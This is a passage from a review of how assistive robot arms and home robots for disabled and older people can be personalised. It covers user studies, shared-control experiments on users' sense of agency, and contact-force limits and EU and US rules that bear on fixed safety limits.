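| Miscellaneous | 9 | Speed, keeping out of the user's view, saved settings for different places |

The total of 46 types of request is somewhat arbitrary. Help with eating solid food counts as one type, while a web page counts as two, one for sending commands and one for showing information. The account of the study doesn't explain who sorted the requests or how they settled disagreements. The videos also featured the team's own robot, which probably led people to ask for things it could already do. The team later judged that FEAST could meet 36 of the 46, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier systems.

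Most of the requests on the list have little to do with injury, and a maker could let users decide them freely. The main exceptions are speed, bite size, how close the fork comes, how far it enters the mouth, and whether the arm waits for confirmation before it moves. Users want to adjust these too, so a maker can't simply let them change comfort settings and lock every setting that affects safety.

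Jenamani and colleagues also drew three general demands from the conversations: adaptability, transparency and safety. The robot had to remain adaptable after the first setup. Participants expected their preferences to change with the setting, their energy during the day and the progress of their disease. They also wanted to understand what the robot was doing, especially after a change. On safety, one participant said that if they turned to look at something, the robot should not try to feed them in that position.

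People with similar needs for help often wanted opposite things. One wanted the arm to move as fast as it could, perhaps until just before it reached the head. Another, who had a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe), said, "I have a trach and have to eat slowly". As in Helen and Martin's case, separate controls would remove some of this conflict, because the first person meant the arm's speed and the second meant the pace of eating. But a robot that started each bite on a fixed, fast schedule would be wrong for the person with the tracheostomy, and possibly dangerous.

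They also disagreed about robot autonomy. One person wanted the robot to choose the bites during social meals so they wouldn't have to specify each one. Another felt that pressing a switch and then waiting for something to happen would mean losing control. Since these people do not share a robot, individual settings can satisfy them both. Settings help less when two people in the same home disagree about one user's robot.

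### Older people and robots in the home

Older people in design studies have tended to discuss household robots more than feeding arms. Potter and colleagues ran paired workshops at three places in the United Kingdom with 20 people aged 55 to 96, along with some relatives and caregivers. In the first workshop of each pair, small groups discussed fictional characters with different degrees of frailty and went through each character's day, from getting up to going to bed. The characters were meant to spare participants from discussing their own incontinence or loneliness, but many discussed them anyway.

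The researchers then invented six robots to address the problems that had come up, including a cooking assistant, a robot pet, a toileting robot and one that helps people up and down stairs. Participants criticized the designs in the second workshop, usually about two weeks later. They worried most about safety, including what would happen if a robot failed halfway up the stairs. They also worried about control, and one asked, "Can you tell it to stop?" Others wanted to know who would set up and personalize the machines, and who would decide how much exercise a motivational robot should urge its owner to do. Several dreaded the upkeep, and one said that "we want the robot to look after us", not the other way round.

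Olatunji and colleagues invited twelve adults aged 60 to 97, seven of them with a cognitive impairment, to a simulated home to try Stretch, a wheeled robot with a telescoping arm. Participants watched it on video, then watched it help a researcher, then took a bottle of water from it and made a video call on its tablet. They wanted it to do routine jobs, such as recharging itself, without being asked, but also wanted to be able to overrule or stop it. One participant thought it should leave people the tasks they could still manage, because they would lose strength if they stopped doing them. The researchers steered Stretch with a game controller to simulate voice control, so participants were judging a robot that seemed to understand speech better than one with real voice control might.

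Participants in *Beyond Companionship* (2025), a study of robotic pets for older adults, wanted to adjust the pet's voice, movement and responsiveness. They also spoke positively about letting relatives move it or talk through it remotely. *Beyond Companionship* points out that a relative could use the same feature to monitor or intrude on the older person. It proposes that the pet use visual and audio signals to indicate who is connected and whether that person is controlling it. Asking people what they want may not reveal risks they haven't experienced.

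### When participants set the questions

In most of these studies, researchers decided what to ask. *Disability Rights and Robotics* (Savage and Curran, 2023) describes a British project that gave participants more say. Its 25 members included five young people from a college who had experience of disability, and five adults who were disabled, had mental health conditions or cared for a family member. The rest were students, academics and a cartoonist. The academics chose the overall method, but before the project began the group discussed what would make it ethical, and members used paper tablecloths to write down their own questions about robots.

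The members then tried Double, a remotely driven screen on wheels, and Pepper, a talking humanoid about 120 centimetres tall. A robotics academic explained that Pepper's hand could not squeeze hard enough to hurt anyone, and that infrared cameras could show care staff that a resident was up at night without showing the resident's face. This did not reassure the disabled members and carers, who kept asking who would control the data. Some also asked whether a carer could turn the robot on and off. A fixed safety limit on grip does not stop a person from using the robot to watch the user.

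The project also excluded some of its own members. Pepper could not understand a participant who spoke through speech software, and the organizers had not checked this beforehand. The group had planned three sessions at the laboratory, but the pandemic stopped them after one. When the work moved online, the college could not support the young people at home, so none of them took part in the later analysis. Savage and Curran discuss both failures openly, which makes their account more useful.

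### What these methods miss

One or two community researchers cannot represent everyone who might use a robot. In the three projects that Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues compare, all the long-term partners were technology enthusiasts. This matters for personalization because an enthusiast may enjoy a long settings menu that another user would find exhausting. Partners can also supply some of the data they help to collect. The social dining results include Schrenk's remarks alongside the participants', and the 21 people in FEAST's study include the two who helped make its videos.

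Long partnerships reveal things that a single interview would probably miss. One partner's voice was stronger on some days than others, which affected how well speech recognition worked. Another partner wanted to use a robot to play with his granddaughter, who had barely acknowledged him. After three sessions, he and his granddaughter had begun to form a relationship. Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues recommend combining such partnerships with brief studies of many people. One of their teams took a robot arm to a trade fair for rehabilitation equipment and ran individual sessions with 24 disabled people in four days.

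Some study methods exclude people no matter how large the sample is. A 90-minute video call is hard for someone who cannot speak or tires quickly. The restaurant researchers built a voice-operated storyboard tool because many disabled people cannot draw by hand, but a person who cannot speak would struggle to use it. Olatunji and colleagues excluded anyone with a dementia diagnosis, and Potter and colleagues acknowledge that their workshops did not directly represent people with dementia or severe frailty. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) lists separate workshops that the same British network held with health professionals. Professionals know a lot about severe frailty, but they may prefer a robot that makes their own work easier.

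Participants also judge descriptions and videos more often than physical robots. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* notes that workshops, focus groups and interviews are the most common techniques, and that participants typically have no contact with a robot. Someone watching a video can tell whether an arm would block their view, but not how it feels when a fork approaches their face. Even informed users can misjudge a setting. At a real meal, one of FEAST's community researchers chose a countdown that then distracted them from the conversation.

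Defenders of these methods reply that they are meant to find needs, not to measure how common they are. Small samples can do this fairly well. Suppose one in ten potential users has a particular need and would mention it if asked. A random sample of 21 people would then reveal it 89% of the time (1 − 0.9²¹), and a sample of six would reveal it 47% of the time. If only one user in 50 has the need, a sample of 21 would miss it about two times in three. But the real samples are not random, and if everyone with the need is unable to take part, the researchers have no chance of finding it, however many other people they interview. Missing a rare need can also be dangerous, for example when a user has an unusual difficulty with swallowing.

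The reply is right about what a single case can establish. One person with a tracheostomy is enough to show that users must be able to slow the meal down. Choosing the robot's default speed, or the maximum that no user should be able to exceed, requires other evidence. Researchers do not always keep to this distinction. Nanavati and colleagues rated possible features as high, medium or low priority based on their interviews, and suggested that a start-up might begin with the high-priority ones. A company that did so would be inferring what the whole market wants from a handful of people, mostly men and mostly recruited through one man's contacts.

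## Laboratory experiments on how much control users want to keep

Design studies record what people expect to want from a robot, while laboratory experiments let them steer a real robotic arm with different amounts of help. Researchers can then compare people's preferences with their performance. Preferences seem to depend a good deal on how well a person can steer without help, and the results do not point to one ideal amount.

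Steering a robot arm is hard partly because the arm can move in more ways than most users can command at once. *An assistive robot that enables people with amyotrophia to perform sequences* points out that a two-axis joystick is enough for a powered wheelchair. A robot hand needs six numbers to set its position and angle, and at least one more to open and close. A joystick user therefore has to keep switching modes, perhaps using one to move the hand and another to tilt it.

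Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, describe a participant who had a Kinova arm without any automation. He said that steering it to pick up one piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. With the experiment's largely automated arm, a bite took an average of 90 seconds.

### How shared control combines two commands

Between steering everything and steering nothing lies shared control, which many papers call "shared autonomy". A common version takes a weighted average of two commands:

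a_output = α · a_robot + (1 − α) · a_user

Each command gives a direction and a speed for the robot's hand. The weight α runs from 0, where the arm follows only the user, to 1, where it follows only the robot's software.

Suppose a user pushes the joystick to the right, towards a mug, but the software predicts that they want the glass straight ahead. If the user's and the software's commands are equal in size, the arm turns away from the user's direction by an angle whose tangent is α / (1 − α).

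| α | Turn away from the user's direction | Speed, relative to either command alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.25 | 18° | 79% |
| 0.5 | 45° | 71% |
| 0.75 | 72° | 79% |
| 1 | 90° | 100% |

At α = 0.5, the arm heads for the gap between the mug and the glass and reaches neither. It also slows down because the two commands partly cancel, and it would stop if they were exactly opposite.

When the commands nearly agree, α has little effect. If they are only 10° apart, even α = 0.75 turns the arm 7.5° from where the user pointed. So α alone doesn't show how much control a user has lost at a given moment.

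Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, therefore propose measuring the "disagreement angle" between the user's command and the arm's actual motion. In the mug example, this angle is 18°, 45° or 72°, depending on α. A robot can calculate it continuously without interrupting the user, and could in principle lower α whenever the angle stayed large.

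### Measuring the sense of agency

The disagreement angle is meant as a live measure of one part of the sense of agency, a person's feeling of controlling their actions and the results. It draws on the comparator model in cognitive science, in which people compare the result they expected from an action with the result they got and feel less in control when they notice a mismatch.

Researchers usually measure the sense of agency by asking people about it. Collier and colleagues had people rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." A less direct method uses intentional binding, people's tendency to judge the delay between an action and its effect as shorter when they caused the effect themselves. Researchers ask people to estimate the delay and treat shorter estimates as a sign of agency. Both kinds of measure can work with people who are severely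 paralysed. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* draws on two experiments with a tetraplegic man who moved his own hand through a brain implant and electrical stimulation. In one he rated his sense of agency, and in the other the researchers inferred it from when he thought his movements had happened.

Collier and colleagues assume that users expect the arm to go exactly where the joystick points. That is doubtful for someone whose hands are unreliable. If a tremor throws the joystick 40° off course and the software corrects it, the disagreement angle is 40°, even though the arm went where the person intended. The measure would then register a loss of agency when the person might well feel more in control.

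*Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* cites studies in which people controlled a system with unpredictable delays or other disturbances. They reported a greater sense of agency when assistance improved their performance, even if they knew about the assistance. Other researchers it cites suggest that this benefit may not appear when people already feel firmly in control without help.

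### Three weeks with a robot arm

The early and much-cited paper *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, 2010) compared manual with automatic control of a robot arm. Ten potential users with spinal cord injuries, randomly divided into two groups, used the arm to fetch six household objects from a high shelf and a low one. The manual group commanded each movement and rotation of the robot's hand. The automatic group clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm reached for it and grasped it. Each person had one session of one to two hours a week for three weeks, with an occupational therapist present.

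In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Hazlett-Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), the automatic group needed fewer commands than the manual group. By the end of the study, though, the two groups took about the same time per task, because the manual users had become much faster with practice. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about the arm's effect on their competence, adaptability and self-esteem, scored from −3 to +3. The manual group averaged 2.19 and the automatic group 2.00.

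In this experiment, automation greatly reduced users' effort but did not visibly increase their satisfaction. In interviews, participants said they could benefit from the automation but also liked being in charge. Later papers often cite the experiment as evidence that users prefer control to convenience, but the results don't support that claim. If there were five people in each group, the standard error of the difference between groups would be about 0.3, so the gap of 0.19 could easily be due to chance. The automatic group also scored higher on self-esteem, and no participant used both modes, so none could compare them.

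Kim and colleagues also found that people who needed more clicks tended to be less satisfied, and that this correlation was much stronger in the automatic group (−0.90) than in the manual group (−0.30). They suggest that users forgive their own clumsiness more readily than a machine's. This seems plausible, and it would matter for any robot that takes over a task it sometimes gets wrong, but with so few people, one bad session could account for most of the correlation in the automatic group.

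### Letting users tune the help

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let people choose how much help they received. Seventeen participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, steered a robotic arm towards objects to grasp or scoop from. The software used the direction of their commands and the distance from the robot's hand to each object to estimate which object they wanted. It set α higher when it was more confident.

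Three settings controlled this relationship: the confidence level at which the software began to help, the level at which it gave its full help, and the maximum value of α. Participants didn't need to understand these settings to adjust them. They tried full manual control and three preset levels of help, then said "more", "less" or "a little more", and an operator changed the settings. If someone asked for more and then immediately for less, the operator halved the size of the next step. Everyone found a level they were happy with, in ten minutes on average.

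In seven of the 34 rounds of tuning, people settled on a level that made them slower than the highest preset did. In 14, the level they chose made them switch modes more often. They had already tried the highest preset, so they were apparently willing to accept less speed or more mode switching in exchange for control. However, in 27 of the 34 rounds they weren't clearly slower, so the experiment doesn't suggest that most people accept a slower robot in order to steer it.

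When participants adjusted the robot's assistance for their second task, those with spinal cord injuries asked for more on average, while uninjured participants asked for less, even though they then performed worse. Four people are too few to establish how injured users behave in general, but the result is a good reason to distrust experiments in which students stand in for disabled users. Steering a robot arm may be an interesting challenge for a student, but it is less interesting for someone who needs the arm to get a cup of coffee.

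With their chosen settings, the injured participants' times no longer differed significantly from the other participants' (p = 0.096). Gopinath and colleagues call the two groups' performance "statistically equivalent", but a study with only four injured people could easily have missed a real difference.

### Choosing how a feeding arm works

Of the experiments on feeding arms, the one by Bhattacharjee and colleagues had participants most like the intended users. Ten people aged 28 to 57 with mobility impairments ate fruit from a fork held by a robot arm. Six had little movement, and two of these could barely move their necks.

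In the version with the least robot autonomy, the participant chose whether the fork went into the fruit straight or tilted, when it approached, and at which of two angles it arrived. In three other versions, the robot made one of these decisions. The researchers staged errors in some trials, such as a failed attempt to pick up the fruit, and the robot then corrected them itself. Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor going through the same trials.

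Neither group showed a statistically significant preference for more or less robot autonomy, but the samples were so small that this is weak evidence that people are indifferent. The versions were also more alike than their names suggest, since in all of them the robot carried out every movement and the participant chose the food. The experiment therefore tested whether people want to choose the angle of a fork, and people who don't care much about that may still care a lot about choosing their food.

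One participant wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything else, but said "what I do want to control is the speed". Another thought the robot should work by itself until it failed to pick something up, and then ask him what to do. Both requests are more specific than a general preference for high or low autonomy, and a designer could meet both in one robot.

The six people with more severe impairments gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about control and effort, and on average across all the questions about robot autonomy. This fits with Gopinath's injured participants requesting more help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people who can do more for themselves expect more of a robot. On average, participants said they would tolerate failures in picking up food about 30% of the time and failures in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time.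 Nobody noticed when the robot waited five seconds too long before approaching.

In a companion experiment, the same ten people rated voice control higher when eating alone and a silent web page higher in company, which is consistent with the interviews about social meals. They rated the faster of two speeds slightly safer when alone and slightly less safe in company, but neither difference was statistically significant.

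### A dial for α

Collier and colleagues let 24 participants control the blending rule themselves. Participants used a joystick to bring a robot hand to an object. The software always had the correct target and pulled the arm in a straight line towards it. The joystick set the speed, so only the direction was blended, and the arm stayed still unless the participant moved the joystick.

In the first part, the researchers set α without telling participants its value. Ratings of agency fell as α rose. Participants also tended to feel more in control when the hand took a longer, less efficient path (a correlation of 0.52), so there was some trade-off between agency and performance. The trade-off was not strict, because in some trials with high α the path was close to the shortest possible and the participant still rated their agency above neutral.

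The disagreement angle was larger in trials with low agency ratings, as Collier and colleagues had predicted. But raising α pulls the arm further from the user's command whenever the robot's command differs, so α could explain both the larger angles and the lower ratings. To find out whether the angle helps explain the ratings beyond the effect of α, researchers would have to hold α constant and vary how often the robot and the user disagree. The correlations also treat 120 ratings from 24 people as independent, which makes them look more certain than they are.

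Most participants could tell two levels of help apart when α differed by 0.2 or more, but at a difference of 0.1 most thought they were the same. A robot that adjusts α by itself could therefore take over the steering in steps too small to notice. Displaying the current α, as Collier and colleagues did in the second part, is an easy precaution.

In that second part, participants could turn a dial to set α anywhere from 0 to 1. In 53.6% of the 192 trials, average α was at or near 0.5. It was around 1 in another 20.3% of trials and at 0 in only 4.7%. The dial started at 0.5 in every trial, and in two-thirds of trials nobody changed it while the arm was in use, so the averages near 0.5 may not mean that people like an even split. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value may have influenced people, and that turning a dial while steering may have been too much trouble.

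The results may reflect the default setting more than users' preferences. If people mostly leave a setting where they find it, whoever chooses the starting value strongly influences how much control users keep. A second experiment could start some people at 0.2 and others at 0.8 and test whether they converge. Among participants who ended up at an extreme, full automation was about four times as common as full manual control, although the researchers had told participants that speed did not matter. More than half of the participants were aged 18 to 24, and Collier and colleagues caution against applying the results directly to disabled people.

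### Who programs the robot

All these experiments treat control as divided between the user and the robot. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, also considered control by other people. They asked 21 participants, aged 18 to 34 and mostly women, to imagine owning four versions of a household robot. The user steers the first. The second learns from the user's demonstrations and then works by itself. The third works by itself on the manufacturer's program, and a professional operates the fourth remotely. Participants rated their expected sense of agency with each robot from 1 to 5.

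Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the ratings. The predicted rating starts at 3.365 for the robot that the user steers. The model subtracts 0.865 if the robot acts autonomously and 1.996 if a third party programs or operates it, and adds back 0.980 if both are true.

| Robot | Calculation | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| The user steers it | 3.365 | 3.37 |
| The user teaches it, then it acts alone | 3.365 − 0.865 | 2.50 |
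| It acts alone on the manufacturer's program | 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 | 1.48 |
| A remote professional steers it | 3.365 − 1.996 | 1.37 |

Users keep most of their sense of agency with the robot they teach because it incurs only the smaller of the two penalties. Measured from the bottom of the scale, which is 1, its rating is about 63% as high as that of the robot the user steers, while the manufacturer's robot reaches about 20%. Once a third party is in charge, whether the robot acts by itself makes almost no difference, because the 0.980 cancels the 0.865. In this survey, people minded control by others more than automation.

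The result changes for participants who said they trusted the third party. For them, the model adds 1.250, which raises the professional's robot to 2.62, slightly above the one that the user teaches. A caregiver who sets up a robot is also a third party, but the user may trust a caregiver far more, or less, than a stranger, and the survey did not cover caregivers.

The descriptions of the robots differed in more than who programmed them. Participants read that they could use a controller to take over the robot they had taught if they disliked what it was doing. The description of the manufacturer's robot did not mention this option and said the robot might start chores without being asked. Some of the benefit that Yang and colleagues attribute to programming may therefore come from being able to interrupt the robot. Participants also rated only descriptions, and none of them had to spend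 time teaching a robot.

The survey also asked which robot people would want for particular tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred one of the two autonomous robots. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves and ranked the manufacturer's robot last. Some participants, however, ranked the user-steered robot lower because they doubted they could control it well.

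### When steering is very difficult

In some recent experiments, participants clearly preferred more help, and in most of these experiments steering without help was very hard. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 healthy people worked in pairs to serve themselves food and drink with robots in a simulated kitchen. They controlled the robots with their eyes and with brain signals read through a cap, and could cancel a command by clenching their jaw. The brain signals were a poor guide to what participants wanted, since the software correctly identified which of two movements they were imagining only 59% of the time.

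At the lowest level of robot autonomy, participants drove the robot by looking at parts of the screen, and two of 15 pairs completed the task. At the middle level, they chose a destination and the robot drove there by itself, and 12 pairs succeeded. At the highest level, they chose only the food and drink, and ten pairs succeeded. The task took 151 seconds on average at the highest level, compared with 425 at the middle level. Participants found the highest level easier to use and less work, and they generally preferred it.

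The loss of agency was slight. Positive feelings of agency varied across the three levels (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly. This may be because participants at the highest level still decided what to eat and drink. The levels also used different controls. The middle level let people select objects with their eyes, while the highest relied on the unreliable brain signals, which probably made it succeed less often. Douglas and colleagues warn against treating any one level as best in general.

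UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system that reads brain signals through a cap while an AI "co-pilot" uses a camera view of the table to infer what the person is trying to do. Four people used it to move four blocks with a robot arm. One of them, a man paralysed from the waist down, finished in about six and a half minutes with the co-pilot and could not finish without it. His control of a cursor also improved fourfold, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*.

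At α = 0 this man had full control but could not move the blocks, so the co-pilot arguably did not take control away from him. But these results cover only speed and success, so they don't show how much help he would choose if he could move the blocks without it.

*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested shared control with a newer kind of robot software, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Of the 14 non-disabled participants, 13 used a gamepad to help a real robot arm stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The model succeeded 8.3% of the time by itself, and people steering without it succeeded 34.5% of the time. Together they succeeded 64% to 77% of the time, depending on how the system combined their commands, and people had to steer for less than half of each task. None of the participants who used the real arm ranked steering without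 the model first.

These participants liked having help, but the version with the most successes and the most first-place votes gave them complete control whenever they touched the controls, rather than blending their commands with the model's. The model resumed when they let go. In the simulated tasks, equal blending succeeded no more often than unaided steering. Zhou and colleagues point out that one of those tasks required people to push directly against the model's motion for some time, which is where equal blending works worst.

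An expert user with quadriplegia also tested the system at home. Shared control maintained or improved this person's success and saved time. A result from one user is weak evidence, and skill may affect how much help people want as much as disability does. A beginner with a new injury might want a lot of help at first and less after a year of practice. Kim's manual users might have changed in the same way if the study had continued.

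A robot can also help only when asked. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, a man with no movement or sensation below his injury steered a mobile robot at home for twelve days, using faint muscle signals from his forearms. When he wanted help, he named an object aloud and the robot lined itself up with it. The researchers chose gestures to suit the signals he could produce, and reduced the number for his right hand because the software recognized that hand's gestures less accurately. Adapting the gestures to a user in this way gives them more control without changing α, because more of what they intend reaches the robot.

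### Preferring control and being safe with it

People can prefer to steer even when they do it badly. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people without disabilities failed about two-thirds of the time when they steered alone, and the researchers ended a trial if anything fell over. At home, a cup that falls over might spill hot tea. In the simulated kitchen, Douglas and colleagues found that people sometimes moved the robot's base by accident, which made its next grasp less likely to work. The participants in Yang's survey most wanted to steer when a mistake could hurt someone, which is also when poor steering does the most harm.

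That means a preference for control cannot settle whether control is safe. It doesn't justify handing those tasks to the robot, though, because Zhou's model did far worse alone than the people did. These experiments provide little evidence about safety, since they mostly measured time, effort, path length and success. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed their study so that any way a participant told the fork to pick up the fruit would work, and they staged errors only when the robot decided. They acknowledge that real users can choose badly too.

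The researchers also set some limits that participants could not change. Gopinath's arm could not exceed 20 centimetres per second along any axis, and Collier's could not exceed 10, regardless of the help settings. The feeding arm had a protected zone around the face, stopped at a light touch, and had an operator beside it who could halt it. Letting users choose how much to steer within limits set by someone else is a workable model for a home robot, but the experiments do not show where those limits should be, because the researchers did not vary them.

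The blending rule itself creates a hazard when users let go of the joystick, which many will expect to stop the arm. In Collier's system, letting go does stop it. But if software treats a released joystick as a command of zero and blends it at α = 0.5, the arm keeps moving at half the robot's chosen speed. In Zhou's system, letting go gives the model full control. Someone who switched from Collier's arm to Zhou's could let go in alarm and set the arm moving. A stop command therefore has to bypass the blend and work at every value of α, including any the user has chosen.

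## Safety standards and laws that set the fixed limits

The researchers who limited their robot arms to 10 or 20 centimetres per second chose those limits themselves. A company that sells robots has to justify its limits to regulators, usually by following technical standards. These standards are mostly voluntary, but following a recognised one is often the easiest way to show that a product meets the law. The standards and laws mostly make the manufacturer responsible for working out specific limits, such as the maximum speed for a fork approaching a face, which none of them sets.

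### ISO 13482

The main safety standard for robots in the home is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots (which fetch and carry), physical assistant robots (which help people move or lend them strength), and person carrier robots. It allows robots to touch people on purpose, which many older machine standards were written to prevent.

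The manufacturer first lists the hazards and estimates how likely and how serious each one is. It then tries to remove them through design, for instance by fitting a soft spoon instead of a metal fork. If a hazard remains, it adds protective measures such as a speed cap or a force sensor. The manufacturer must tell users about any risk that is left, called the residual risk. Obi's requirement that diners be able to chew and swallow unaided is an example of this information.

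The aim is to reduce each risk to an "acceptable level", and the manufacturer judges what is acceptable.

ISO 13482 also excludes medical devices, but many robots for disabled people are legally medical devices. A separate standard, IEC 80601-2-78, covers medical robots that compensate for impaired movement. Manufacturers of medical robots can still borrow methods from ISO 13482, but they can't assume that following it is enough.

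ISO confirmed the 2014 edition in 2020 and has since been revising it. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It also covers commercial robots but still excludes medical ones. The 2014 edition covers robots that carry people, but an earlier draft of the second edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), had no requirements for carrying people.

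In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the update covers hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits, test methods or means of enforcement suited to people and robots working together. Governments normally handle enforcement, so that objection seems misdirected. The lack of test methods matters more, because without them two manufacturers can both call a risk acceptable and mean different things.

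### How hard a robot may press

The best-known contact limits were written for factory robots. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people without a fence, lists a maximum force and pressure for each part of the body. The revised ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, now includes it, according to The Robot Report.

| Part of the body | Maximum force | Maximum pressure |
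|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Shin | 130 N | 220 N/cm² |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 N | 120 N/cm² |

These figures apply when a robot presses on or traps someone. For a brief knock, the specification allows twice these values on most of the body, but not on the face. Designers are supposed to prevent contact with the face wherever they reasonably can, but a feeding arm approaches it perhaps 30 times a meal. The specification sets no limit for the inside of the mouth.

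For the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small metal probe against 100 healthy adults until they began to feel pain. Each limit is the 75th percentile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers reported pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a review of published research and mark roughly where minor injuries such as bruises begin.

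Force and pressure limits can allow very different amounts of force from the same utensil. If the tips of a fork's four tines have a combined area of 0.04 square centimetres, the fork reaches the pressure limit for the face, 110 newtons per square centimetre, at 4.4 newtons (110 × 0.04), well below the force limit of 65 newtons.

The specification also has a simplified way to turn a force limit into a speed limit, which treats the body as a spring that the robot squeezes:

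v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot

Here v is the speed at impact, F is the peak force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the moving masses of the person and the robot. For the face, the specification gives a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 4.4 kilograms. Assuming the moving part of Helen's robot arm behaves like a 3-kilogram mass, μ is about 1.8 kilograms. An impact at about 18 centimetres per second would then produce a peak force of 65 newtons. At her current speed cap of 10 centimetres per second, the peak force would be about 37 newtons, and at 15 centimetres per second it would be about 55 newtons.

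At Helen's 15 centimetres per second, the arm would stay within the force limit, but the metal fork would exceed the pressure limit at little more than 1 centimetre per second. A spoon that spread the force over a full square centimetre would meet both limits at 15 centimetres per second. In this rough model, changing the utensil helps more than slowing the arm, which illustrates why the standards put design before protective measures.

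In the model, the force peaks about 8 milliseconds after contact, so an arm whose force sensor triggers a stop at 1 newton can still push much harder than that unless it reacts extremely fast or has some give.

### When a robot is a medical device

Both the EU and the United States decide whether an assistive robot is a medical device mainly by what the manufacturer intends it for. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a product can be a medical device if it is meant for the "alleviation of, or compensation for, an injury or disability". A robotic arm sold to feed people who cannot feed themselves fits that description fairly easily, but the same arm sold to bring anyone a drink probably does not.

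US medical device law covers products intended to treat or mitigate a disease or condition, or to affect how the body works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts simple eating aids in Class I, its lowest-risk class, and most manufacturers can sell them without FDA review. Powered wheelchairs and exoskeletons are in Class II, which the FDA usually reviews before sale. A talking robot that only offers company would normally fall outside these rules, but one marketed as a treatment for anxiety might not.

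Whether a robot is classified as a medical device or as machinery affects how much risk the law tolerates. EU medical-device law lets a manufacturer weigh the remaining risks against the benefit to the patient. Machinery law is less flexible because it requires manufacturers to remove hazards or, if they cannot, minimise the risks. A user who would accept a little more risk to eat with friends has a better argument under the medical rules, although the manufacturer still does the weighing.

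### The EU's machinery and AI rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 on 20 January 2027. It covers most robots that are not medical devices. Medical devices that are also machines must meet its safety requirements where these are more specific than the medical ones, so parts of it could apply to Helen's arm. It does not cover machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, probably including most of the arms in the shared-control experiments.

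Its annex on safety requirements comes close to defining a fixed safety limit. Manufacturers must set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. "Operator" includes anyone who installs, adjusts or cleans the machine, so Helen and Martin are both operators.

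This rule forbids only dangerous changes. A speed slider that runs from 2.5 to 10 centimetres per second is lawful if the whole range is safe, and the user can choose any speed within it. The regulation also supports some personalization, because it requires designers to allow for differences in people's size, strength and stamina, and to avoid making them work at the machine's pace.

Other requirements could affect disputes within a household. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the others, except for stop controls. If Helen's switch and Martin's phone both count as control positions, Martin could not steer the arm while Helen was using her switch, but either of them could stop it. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. This record might show that somebody had slowed the arm, but the regulation does not entitle Helen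 to see it.

A machine whose behaviour changes as it learns ("self-evolving behaviour") must stay within its defined task and space and be correctable at any time. An outside body must assess any learning software that performs a safety function. Manufacturers can assess most home robots that lack such software themselves.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. These duties would therefore not apply to a feeding arm that its manufacturer may certify alone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the duties and moved the detailed AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation.

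| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent AI requirements for machinery |

The European Commission still has to write the machinery requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French occupational risk body, notes that their real effect will depend on the wording. According to a statement in the minutes of the Council of the EU, the Commission was "deeply concerned" about the deadlines for two of its follow-up tasks under the Omnibus.

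The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. Software intended only for user assistance or convenience does not perform a safety function, which seems to exclude most personalization. However, a component still counts if its failure endangers someone's health. Software that learns how large a bite Helen likes is a convenience, but she could choke if it gets the size wrong, so it isn't obvious how an assessor would classify it.

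### When a robot that learns needs a new assessment

Suppose Helen's robotic arm learns from her corrections and, over a month, raises its usual speed from 5 to 9 centimetres per second. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change after sale is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protection necessary. That protection must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

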